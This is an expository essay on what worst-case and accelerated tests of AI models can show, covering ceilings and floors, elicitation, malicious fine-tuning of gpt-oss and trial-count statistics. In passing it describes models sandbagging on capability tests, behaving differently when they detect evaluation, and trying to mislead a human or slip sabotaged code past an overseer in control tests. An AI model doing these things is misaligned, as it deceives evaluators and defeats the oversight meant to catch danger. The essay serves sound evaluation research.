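# Worst-case and accelerated tests of AI models: when a result shows safety and when it only sets a ceiling

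## Harsher-than-use tests and the words used to describe them

Engineers often test a product under worse conditions than it will meet in normal use. For example, a builder might load a shelf rated for 50 kg with 200 kg. If the shelf holds, that is strong evidence that it will hold 50 kg, because the heavier load strains the brackets in the same way but more severely. If it breaks, the builder learns little about how it will do under 50 kg, because it might have given way at 60 kg or at 190 kg.

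This is a *harsher-than-use test*, meaning that its designers intend its conditions to be at least as likely to produce failure as any the product will meet in use. AI developers, and the government institutes and non-profits that check their models, now run many such tests. They train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, switch off the filters that normally screen its answers, give it powerful tools and let it attempt a task many times. Some people read a good result as proof that the released model is safe, and others read a bad result as a forecast of what the model will do once the public has it. Either reading may be right in a given case, but both depend on assumptions that the test alone does not establish, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to name those assumptions.

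### Ceilings, floors and tolerance

The inference from 200 kg to 50 kg assumes *dominance*, which means that the test conditions are at least as bad as every condition in use for the failure in question. A load of 200 kg for ten minutes in a dry workshop is surely more likely to snap the shelf than a load of 50 kg, but it isn't obviously more likely to make the shelf sag than 50 kg for ten years in a damp cellar.

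Where dominance holds, the test gives a *ceiling*, a value that a risk in deployment (real use by real users) will not exceed if the stated assumptions hold. If a 200 kg load snaps one shelf in a hundred, a 50 kg load should snap no more than one in a hundred, leaving aside sampling error. A *floor* is a value that the product has been shown to reach and may exceed. For example, a model that has found ten bugs in a program can find at least ten.

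A ceiling is useful only to someone who has decided how much risk to accept. The accepted level of risk, fixed in advance for a stated use, is the *tolerance*. A shop that will accept one snapped shelf in 10,000 can't approve a design based on a ceiling of one in 100, even though the actual rate may be low enough.

A *null result* is a test result in which the failure or dangerous capability that the testers looked for did not appear, as when a hundred shelves are loaded and none snaps. The word "pass" can be confusing in tests of AI models, because doing badly at a dangerous task is the safer result. Here, "pass" always means the reassuring outcome.

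### A model tested at its worst

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone could download and retrain. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how reliably their models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that such figures describe the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. They tried to find what they call the "ceiling for adversarial misuse" by modifying the model themselves, as an attacker would.

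They used *malicious fine-tuning*, which means training a model, as an attacker might, to comply with harmful requests and do well at a dangerous task, then measuring the result. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% without much loss of general ability. A model trained to comply with requests that the released version refuses is called a *helpful-only model*. They then trained this model further on biology problems with a web browser, and on hacking puzzles with a command line. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

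The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' baseline on that set. The retrained model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On OpenAI's own four biology benchmarks, it scored slightly higher than o3, an older OpenAI model, on one and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the danger level it labels "High". According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

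This is about as close as AI testing gets to loading a shelf with more weight than it will carry in use. OpenAI's engineers used their best in-house training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. But the weights stay in circulation while methods improve, so attackers will be able to use stronger methods than they could at the time of the test.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

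The zero and the better-than-expert score were both correct. They measured different things.

A model has a *capability*, on the definition that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, if it would usually succeed at something if it tried, barring unfavorable background conditions. Its *propensities* are its behavioral tendencies, what it tends to do unprompted. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and refrains from doing so: it has the capability and lacks the propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it useful to assess a system's propensity to use its capabilities, as well as the capabilities themselves, when judging how likely they are to cause harm. *Safeguards* are the measures a developer places between a capability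 and a harm, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts. (Refusal training straddles the line, because it works by changing a propensity.)

What counts as a harsh test depends on whether the tester is measuring capability or safeguards. A harsh capability test involves removing the model's refusals and giving it tools, while safeguards have to be left on and attacked. A trial of a helpful-only model can therefore be a very severe test of capability, but it doesn't test safeguards at all, because the model has none.

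Propensities are harder to stress. One approach is the honeypot, a staged situation in which a model could do harm, apparently without anyone noticing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that a honeypot can catch bad behavior but denies that good behavior in one is robust evidence of alignment, because a capable system might realize that the situation is staged. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes that it is being tested, as when it remarks in its reasoning that a company's emails look invented. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP about a review by over 100 experts, reports that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behavior accordingly. A propensity test can therefore offer extreme temptations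 and still not be harsher than ordinary use, if the model behaves better when it notices that it is being tested.

### Finding faults, bounding risk and estimating a rate

A test designed for one purpose may also be useless for another. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defense equipment, describes a procedure called highly accelerated life testing. Engineers expose something like a circuit board to rising heat and vibration until it malfunctions, then look for the root cause. They want to find weak points while the design can still change. They don't use the results to assess reliability, because the tests are short, the stresses are extreme and the failures are often unlikely to occur in normal operation. Much AI red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, has the same purpose. The testers find a prompt that gets past the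 model's refusals, and the developer trains the model against it. The number of such prompts they find is a poor guide to how often users will come across one by accident.

The loaded-shelf test and the work on gpt-oss are both meant to bound risk. The tester needs dominance, meaning that failure is at least as likely in the test as in use, and a result below the tolerance. For the shelf, the tester doesn't have to know how the chance of failure changes between 50 and 200 kg, only that it doesn't go down as the load goes up.

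An *accelerated test* estimates the failure rate in normal use by raising the stress, or the share of hard cases, so that failures happen sooner, and then using an equation to convert the result to normal use. Manufacturers do a mild version of this when they run a household appliance 24 hours a day to fit years of use into months. For components, they may raise the stress itself and fit an equation that relates time to failure under extreme use to time to failure under normal use. The National Research Council cautions that the first guess at this equation may often prove invalid, and that the technique is most useful where one type of failure predominates and depends on one type of stress.

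Suppose that one in 1,000 requests from real users is a hard case, and that a model fails on 2% of the cases in a test made up entirely of hard ones but never fails on easy ones. Its failure rate in use is then 2 in 100,000. This estimate depends on the hard cases in the test resembling the ones users will bring, which is difficult to know.

The council also describes the reliability demonstration test, in which engineers run a number of units for a set time under normal conditions and compare the outcome with a target. Because the conditions are normal, the engineers don't have to convert the result to normal use or show that the test was at least as harsh as use. Testers turn to harsher methods largely because failures under normal conditions can be so rare that waiting for enough of them takes too long.

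### The four steps of a capability evaluation

Harsh tests of dangerous capabilities mostly share a structure. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety organization, divides it into four steps and illustrates them with a company that uses a model it does not trust to write software:

1. Specify a risk metric, the quantity that stands for harm. In the example it is proportional to the number of backdoors (hidden ways into the software) that the model inserts over a whole deployment.
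2. Construct a proxy task. The researchers set programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor checks its work.
3. Elicit the capability. A red team prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. The researchers use statistics and game theory to make a conservative estimate of the backdoors in the actual deployment.

A *proxy task* is a safe, measurable task that stands in for a dangerous one, such as debugging a harmless laboratory protocol in place of growing a pathogen. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that a null result is informative only if a system that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the dangerous task. If the weapon can be made without debugging protocols, a low score on protocol debugging is little evidence of safety.

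*Elicitation* means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning or extra computation to bring out the most a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the simple example of letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. *Under-elicitation* is a test score below what the model could have reached with better elicitation. For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. That score was not a ceiling. As Barnett and Thiergart recount, other researchers then put the same model in a better software framework, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use methods that minimize under-elicitation and match the abilities of likely misusers,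 according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

A score may also be low because the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in a test, for example by giving wrong answers in a hacking exam to avoid restrictions on its release. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from withholding effort on safety work itself, such as leaving the hardest vulnerabilities out of a security review. Withholding effort on safety work also matters a great deal, but sandbagging on a capability test means that the score is only a floor on the model's ability, even though it looks like a ceiling.

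One check on both problems is a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability or fault, which testers use to see whether the test would detect it. Several groups have built "password-locked" models to study hidden capabilities, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes. Such a model shows its full skill only when the prompt contains a password, and the testers try to recover the skill without it. If they can't, their null results on other models deserve little weight. Success is encouraging but not decisive, since a model that sandbags of its own accord may use a different mechanism from a model that researchers trained to sandbag.

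Researchers disagree about whether step three can provide what step four needs. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that yields an upper bound on the risk metric. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can establish only floors, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. The two positions are closer on misuse by humans. In the Redwood essay, the tester replaces each untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary" at least as dangerous, which amounts to dominance. The essay suggests that 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone terrorists. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this could work in principle where the evaluators outdo the attackers, though they doubt that current evaluations manage it. When a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and Barnett and Thiergart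 see no way to justify a ceiling at present. The Redwood essay treats that case as a messy empirical question.

Extrapolation is the step testers most easily leave unstated. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends writing down the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of the test, then doing the same for the claim drawn from it. For gpt-oss, the object of the test was a near-final version that OpenAI's staff had retrained. The claim that interests the public covers the released weights, whoever uses them, for as long as copies exist.

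Both a pass and a failure therefore need interpretation. The retrained gpt-oss stayed below High, but that leaves open what the result showed about the model people actually downloaded, and for how long. If it had reached High, we would still need to work out what that showed about the harm to expect from releasing gpt-oss.

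## The argument from a worst-case test to safety

Anyone who takes the gpt-oss result as evidence that the release was safe is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The test measured the failure rate under its own conditions well enough.
2. Dominance holds, so failure is at least as likely in the test as in any conditions the product will meet in use.
3. The resulting ceiling lies below the tolerance.

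If all three premises are true, the product is safe enough for the stated use. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one of them.

The premises need different kinds of support. Testers can establish the measurement in the laboratory if they run enough trials and can reliably tell a failure from a success. The tolerance is a decision about how much harm to accept, so testing cannot determine it. Dominance is a claim about the world outside the laboratory, including people the testers have never met, so running more trials does not help show whether it is true.

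The conclusion is also narrow, since it covers only one kind of failure and one stated use. For example, a model that is no help with pathogens may still be very good at fraud.

When a test looks for a dangerous capability, the "failure" is the model's success at the task, so a harsh test is one that makes success easy, with hints, good tools and many attempts. A very difficult exam is therefore a mild test, which is easy to get backwards. Duvenaud (2024) gives an example in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests that he and a team at the AI company Anthropic had just built. A model that could guess someone's password by looking at them would be very scary, but a model that can't may still be dangerous. He also notes that a task like misleading people can be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up, because a novice who trusts the model is much easier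 to mislead than an expert. A tester who wants a ceiling should therefore use the novice.

### Why the worst context gives a ceiling

To see why the argument works, divide all the use of a product into contexts, where a context is some combination of user, task and surroundings. Write w(c) for the share of use that falls in context c, and r(c) for the failure rate there. Then

risk in use = Σ w(c) r(c) ≤ the largest r(c)

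where Σ means adding up over all the contexts. The shares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Dominance means that the failure rate in the test is at least as high as every r(c), which makes it at least as high as the average too.

Here is an invented product with three contexts:

| Context | Share of use | Failure rate | Share × rate |
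|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Awkward requests | 0.019 | 0.0001 | 0.0000019 |
| Hostile requests | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| All use | 1 | | about 0.00002 |

The product fails about 22 times per million uses. Suppose a harsh test gives a failure rate of 0.05, or one in 20. That is a true ceiling, because it is higher than all three rates in the table, but it is more than 2,000 times the actual rate.

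The ceiling is imprecise, but the tester can set it without knowing the shares. If hostile requests grew from a thousandth of all use to half of it, the average would rise more than 400-fold, to about 0.01. The ceiling would still hold, but an estimate based on last month's traffic would be badly wrong. This is useful to a developer who is about to release a model and has little idea who will use it.

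Now suppose the testers overlooked a context, such as conversations in a language none of them speaks. It makes up a fifth of all use, and the product fails there 30% of the time. The other contexts' shares of use shrink in proportion, and they add a negligible amount to the average. The average failure rate rises to about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the ceiling of 0.05 is false. Repeating the test would make the 0.05 figure more precise, but nothing in the data would reveal the error.

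If the overlooked context made up only a tenth of use, the average failure rate would be about 3%, so the advertised 5% ceiling would hold, but only by luck. People in that context would still face a 30% failure rate. For harms that fall on the user, it's therefore worth checking whether the ceiling holds in each context as well as on average.

A tester who can't rule out overlooked contexts may still be able to show that they make up at most a share u of all use. If the failure rate in the test is T, the overall risk is then at most (1 − u)T + u, even if the product fails every time in the overlooked contexts. With T at 0.05 and u at 0.01, that comes to just under 0.06, only slightly above T. This limit helps much less when the tolerance is very low. To use it to show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, the tester would have to know that overlooked contexts make up less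 than one use in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a product for the general public.

The tolerance also has to be in the same units as the ceiling. A rate of 22 per million means about 11 failures over 500,000 uses. That may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but clearly not if it is a successful attack on a hospital. Duvenaud's team dealt with this by collecting statistics on single interactions, using them to simulate a year's deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and working backwards to the score that should count as too high. The team had previously tried to set thresholds on combinations of narrow skills, such as certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering. Duvenaud says that this became "a big mess" and that they couldn't defend the results.

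### What a pass shows and what a failure leaves open

If dominance holds and a model passes the test, with a result below the tolerance, then the rate in use is below the tolerance too. A failure doesn't show that the rate in use is above the tolerance, because that rate could be anywhere from zero up to the test result.

Suppose the tolerance is one failure in 1,000 uses. The product in the table fails the harsh test with a score of 0.05, although its actual failure rate is about 45 times lower than the tolerance. Another product might also score 0.05 but fail 4% of the time in every context, which is 40 times the tolerance. Since their scores are the same, banning both products because of the test would mean losing a good one. But releasing both, on the assumption that harsh tests always exaggerate, would mean releasing a bad one.

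After a failure, it is therefore sensible to run a second test that is closer to actual use, or to change the product and test it again. The failure may still be very useful to the engineers, who now know one way the product can fail. The product passes if the second test shows a failure rate below the tolerance and its conditions still cover the worst that users will do.

Without dominance a pass loses its force as well. The test is then a measurement of one unusual context, however brutal it looks.

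This asymmetry is useful when a realistic test takes a lot of resources. Testers can start with a method that needs fewer resources and errs toward overstating the risk, approve whatever passes, and use the realistic test for the rest.

### Screening tests for food packaging

European food law uses worst-case tests. Chemicals in a plastic tub can migrate into the food inside it, and *Commission Regulation (EU) No 10/2011* (2011) limits how much may do so. To verify that a new tub complies, a laboratory puts the plastic in contact with food, or with a liquid that stands in for food, under the worst foreseeable conditions of use, then measures what has come out of the plastic.

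Most of the prescribed conditions round up. If food will touch the plastic for between two and six hours, the test lasts six hours, and if the contact temperature will be between 40 and 70 °C, the test is at 70 °C. One row of the table is an exception, because the test for contact of between three and 30 days lasts only ten days. That is shorter than some of the uses it covers, so the argument for dominance has to come from the chemistry. If the laboratory can't reproduce the worst conditions in the oily liquid that normally stands in for fatty food, the regulation requires it to run tests in at least two other liquids and go by the highest result. In terms of the formula, when testers don't know which context is the worst, they measure several and keep the largest r(c).

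The regulation allows alternatives to verification because migration testing is "complex, costly and time consuming", according to a passage quoted in the trade magazine New Food. A manufacturer may use calculations instead if the results are at least as severe. The rules call these alternatives screening methods. One is to measure how much of a substance the plastic contains and assume that all of it ends up in the food. Another is to calculate migration with a model of how substances diffuse through plastic. The law makes dominance a condition of using such a model, by requiring that it be built to "never underestimate real levels of migration".

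Suppose a tub holds 1 kg of food, its plastic contains 3 mg of an additive, and the limit for that additive is 5 mg per kg of food. The tub passes without being tested with food, because even if all the additive migrated, the food would contain only 3 mg per kg. If the plastic contains 8 mg, the tub fails the screening, though perhaps only 0.1 mg would ever migrate into the food.

Under Article 18 of the European Commission's regulation, a finding of non-compliance based on screening "has to be confirmed" by the more realistic verification test. If the methods disagree about a specific substance, the same article says that results obtained in real food prevail over results obtained in a substitute liquid, which in turn prevail over screening results. A manufacturer can therefore rely on a pass in screening, but an inspector has to run the verification test before acting on a failure.

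These rules are still in force. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/351* (2025) rewrote much of the surrounding text but did not change Article 18 or the screening methods. The European Commission lists a February 2026 amendment among those that change only the list of permitted substances.

The 2025 amendment shows how much the words "well enough" matter in the premise about measurement. A reading now counts as over the limit only if the excess is more than 1.64 times the standard uncertainty of the measurement. For low concentrations, the amendment puts that uncertainty at 22% of the reading, so a substance with a limit of 0.05 mg per kg can give a reading of 0.078 and still comply. This rule is reasonable for an inspector who has to prove a breach. Somebody who wants to show that a product is safe should make the allowance in the opposite direction, and ask whether the true value could be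 over the limit even though the reading is under it.

A test can also be too harsh to be informative. If the prescribed time and temperature cause physical or other changes in the plastic that would not occur in the worst foreseeable use, the laboratory has to use the harshest conditions that don't cause them. A lid that melts in the test may release more or less of a chemical than it ever would in a kitchen, so the result doesn't show how much it would release in use. AI developers run a similar risk when they retrain a model to remove its refusals. If the retraining also makes the model less capable, the test underestimates what the original model could do without its refusals.

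Manufacturers can also secure dominance by restricting how a container is used. A container used only for hot filling needs just a two-hour test at 70 °C, whereas one that will also store food at room temperature has to meet the ordinary test conditions. For some substances, the 2025 amendment requires retail instructions listing the foods, times or temperatures to avoid. A restriction that people follow sets w(c) to zero for the contexts it excludes. This works for food containers largely because buyers aren't trying to get the chemicals out, but terms of service won't have the same effect on someone who wants a model's help with a weapon.

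The food rules are strongest when they assume complete migration, because a tub can't release more of a chemical than it contains. The analogy with AI is weakest here, because there is no way to measure the total hacking ability in a set of model weights and then assume, to be safe, that users will extract all of it.

### The objection that a score is only a floor

This is why Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations establish only a floor on a model's capabilities is hard to rebut. A model that fails at a task might succeed after further training, with better software around it, or through a way of interacting with it that no one has thought of yet.

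In the formula, each method of using the model is a context. A tester who has tried 50 methods knows the highest success rate among those 50. The highest rate among all possible methods must be at least as high, and it might be far higher. The dominance premise therefore fails, because the test gives only a floor for the overall highest rate and the argument requires a ceiling.

A model's first score can be far below its ceiling. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows later rose by a factor of 20 with no change to the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart add that scores on other benchmarks also often rise gradually as people find better ways to run the same model.

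One possible way to address the problem is to train the model on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work where people can supply the training data, as with known types of security hole. It doesn't work for abilities that people don't have themselves. For example, a model might be able to find a type of hole that no human has described, and there would be no examples to train it on.

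Language models can learn a skill from the material in front of them while they work, without any change to their weights. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might therefore learn the missing skills during the task, given a long enough attempt and the right documents. It's difficult to predict whether it will, so narrow failures on the components are less reassuring than they seem.

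Finally, testers look only for dangers they have thought of. A language model also trained on genetic sequences might identify a biological threat that human experts have missed, so no one would have written a test for it.

This seems largely right as a claim about what models can do. Nobody can show that a human job applicant lacks hidden skill at burglary either, but we can still hire people because we have long experience of roughly what people can do. Our experience with language models is much shorter, and they have often surprised us.

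### A ceiling for particular users

The safety argument, however, only needs a ceiling on what will happen in use, not on everything the model can do. A method that nobody uses contributes nothing to what happens in use. If a professional locksmith spends a week on a safe and can't open it, the safe may still be possible to open, but its owner has good reason to think that a burglar with a crowbar and an hour won't manage it.

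The same score can therefore set a floor on what a model can do and a ceiling on what its users will get it to do. Suppose that an expert team removes a model's refusals, gives it the best tools available, and gets it to complete 12% of a set of hacking tasks. The model can do at least 12% of them. If the team is better at getting results from the model than anyone who will have access to it, those users will get at most 12%, sampling error aside.

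Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in principle for misuse by humans. They note that evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. But they require that the evaluators be able to find and deal with every route to harm that an attacker could exploit. Whether a given red team can do this is an empirical question that has to be settled case by case.

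Testers' results should be compared with the best result any user will get, because the typical user is not the main concern. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a method that the testers missed. With two million users, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86%. That person can then post it online for people who would never have found it themselves. So a team may be far more skilled than any individual user and still miss methods that the users collectively find.

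There are several situations in which the reply doesn't work, or works only for a while.

Evaluators most obviously lose their advantage in access when attackers have the weights, whether because the developer published them or because somebody stole them. Barnett and Thiergart say that attackers are then on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. A ceiling that depends on the evaluators' special access therefore also depends on the developer's computer security, and Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that a determined state could already steal the weights of leading models. OpenAI never had an advantage in access with gpt-oss because anyone can retrain the released model, so its ceiling depended on skill and methods alone.

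Under the food rules, a reusable plastic box has to go through three successive migration tests. It fails if migration rises from one test to the next by more than measurement error could explain, even if every result is under the limit. If migration is rising, today's result doesn't show how much will migrate at the twentieth use. Results from AI models with fixed weights tend to rise as people learn how to use them, so most of these models would fail by this standard. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can at least repeat the test whenever a better method appears, and restrict access if the result has become too high. It can't restrict access to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

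An evaluation team can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but it might not match a government with specialists and a large budget. Outsiders can't check, because such governments keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart concede that this may matter less for models that don't greatly exceed human ability, because a state may find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to get a model to do the work. This reasoning stops applying once a model can do something the state can't, or can do it with so few resources that the effort is worthwhile. That could be true even of a model below human level, if it allowed attacks on a scale that would otherwise take too many people.

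Outperforming attackers at everything on the list also doesn't help with a threat the list omits, which is the problem of the overlooked context again. A team could be better than every terrorist at virology and hacking and still never examine the route that one of them eventually takes.

The reply is weakest when the worry is about what a model will do on its own. It then depends on whether the testers can draw out the model's abilities better than the model can use them. Barnett and Thiergart think a misaligned system might use its abilities much better than testers can draw them out. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and the testers would then be trying to set a ceiling on the abilities of a system that was working against them.

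Duvenaud's team tried to make progress on this problem by measuring whether a model could do damage under realistic supervision. In one test, the model works with a person who has to make a decision and tries to steer them to the wrong one without arousing suspicion. In another, it tries to slip sabotaged code into a software project while appearing to improve it. An overseer checks the work in both. The team made the settings as rich as they could, with large code bases for example, so that the model could choose its own line of attack and the testers didn't have to guess it. This partly meets the objection about untried methods, but only if the model is really trying. Duvenaud calls the tests "toy" in an important sense. He was also unsure whether they measured the hard part of the skill, and he mentions the view of Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, that the hard part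 of a large attack is not attacking too early.

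## What a test with no failures proves

The best result a tester can hope for is no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but the premise about measurement requires only a number that the rate is unlikely to exceed. That number depends on how many trials the tester ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability p on each trial, and the outcome of one trial has no influence on the others. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

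(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. If a hundred shelves hold, the 95% upper bound on the rate of snapping is about 3%. Seeing no adverse events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic discussion of this point.

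In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The 95% means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test. The bound also covers only the mix of prompts in the test, which may be very different from real traffic.

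### How many trials a tester needs

A tester can also use the calculation in reverse, by starting from a rate that would be unacceptable and asking how many clean trials it takes to be fairly sure of catching it. The error to avoid is a *false pass*, where a product with an unacceptable rate happens to get through without a failure. Kaur's figures are as follows:

| True failure rate | Trials needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% | Chance of a false pass with 520 trials |
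|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to rule out. The shop that accepts one snapped shelf in 10,000 would have to load about 30,000 shelves. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, so a run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not against 1 in 1,000.

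A test that allows no failures can reject good products. Suppose the tolerance is one failure in 1,000 trials and the tester runs 2,995. A product that fails once in 2,000 trials on average, half the tolerated rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once and being rejected. The tester can allow one failure and keep the chance of a false pass at 5% by running about 4,700 trials.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) covers the general case, in which a model succeeds at a dangerous task k times in n independent trials. It explains when a tester may conclude that the model's true success rate is below a given threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also apply their tests to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too little statistical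 power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

They also propose checking the evidence after each trial. The tester compares how probable the results so far would be at an unacceptable rate and at an acceptable one, and stops when the ratio is extreme enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, with the same guarantees.

But someone has to choose the acceptable rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper about automated driving, criticizes one earlier derivation of this rate as arbitrary and notes that the rate greatly affects the amount of testing. For example, suppose the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the tester wants both kinds of error to be at most about 5%. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, the tester needs about 5,900 trials without a failure before stopping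 and approving the product. If it is 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 3,300.

If a tester looks for 20 kinds of failure in the same trials and none appears, the rule of three covers all 20, because "any failure" can count as a single kind. If some appear and others don't, the tester needs a bound that holds for all the unseen kinds at once. Colombi and colleagues give ln(M/0.05)/n as a simple bound for M kinds. With 20 kinds and 520 trials, this is 1.15%, only about twice the original figure. But the tester has to know M. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of kinds is unlimited, no useful bound based only on the number of trials can hold in every case.

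### From a rate per use to a whole deployment

A ceiling of 0.57% per use may sound low, but over a million uses it allows about 5,700 failures.

For a harm so serious that one case would be too many, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure in N uses, which is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model fails once in a million uses on average, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a failure rate below about 1 in 20 million, and showing this would take roughly 58 million trials with no failures.

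If the true failure rate is at the upper bound given by the rule of three, n trials have a 5% chance of all being clean, so another n trials have a 95% chance of including a failure. A clean test of any length is therefore weak evidence that a deployment of the same length will also be clean, and deployments are usually far longer than tests. Testers who need to rule out very rare failures have to make them more common in the test or forecast them from behavior that is easier to observe.

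### Related prompts count as fewer trials

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a set of 520 prompts consists of 52 requests, each phrased in ten ways. If the model treats all ten phrasings alike, the tester has run only 52 independent trials.

Usually the phrasings are only partly alike. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each group counts as one prompt. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153, and the upper bound after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur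 treats this as a rough guide and recommends that developers who need a formal bound use a statistical model that includes the correlation.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models the correlation averaged 0.9, so the benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raised the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

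Test results can look normal even when the test problems aren't independent of each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines mathematics problems generated from templates, using intervals calculated as if the problems were independent. When the problems came from many templates, the interval contained the right value 99% of the time. When they came from a few templates, it contained the right value only 54% of the time, although it was about as wide as before.

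In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 prompts repeatedly at several randomness settings. Models with similar scores on a few samples per prompt sometimes had substantially different failure rates over many. But even a thousand samples per prompt would give a precise failure rate only for those prompts, and little information about the next one a user types. Broadwater also cautions that repeated answers may be correlated, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

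Developers therefore need to state what they are counting. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A claim about deployment needs that number because users receive individual responses.

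The same problem affects grading. A language model that misgrades an answer tends to misgrade it again, so asking it to grade the answer ten times doesn't produce ten independent grades. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### An adaptive campaign is one trial

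A skilled red-teamer sends a message, studies the reply and uses it to write the next message. If a hundred such messages produce no harmful answer, Kaur counts one clean trial rather than a hundred, because each message depended on the ones before it. If the red-teamer started with a bad idea, all hundred may have failed for the same reason. To run a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

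With so few campaigns, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is needed because the approximation 3/n doesn't work. After one clean campaign, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which such campaigns find a fault is 95%. After five, it is 45%. Expert campaigns may be the best way to find faults, but a clean one is a poor way to measure how rare faults are.

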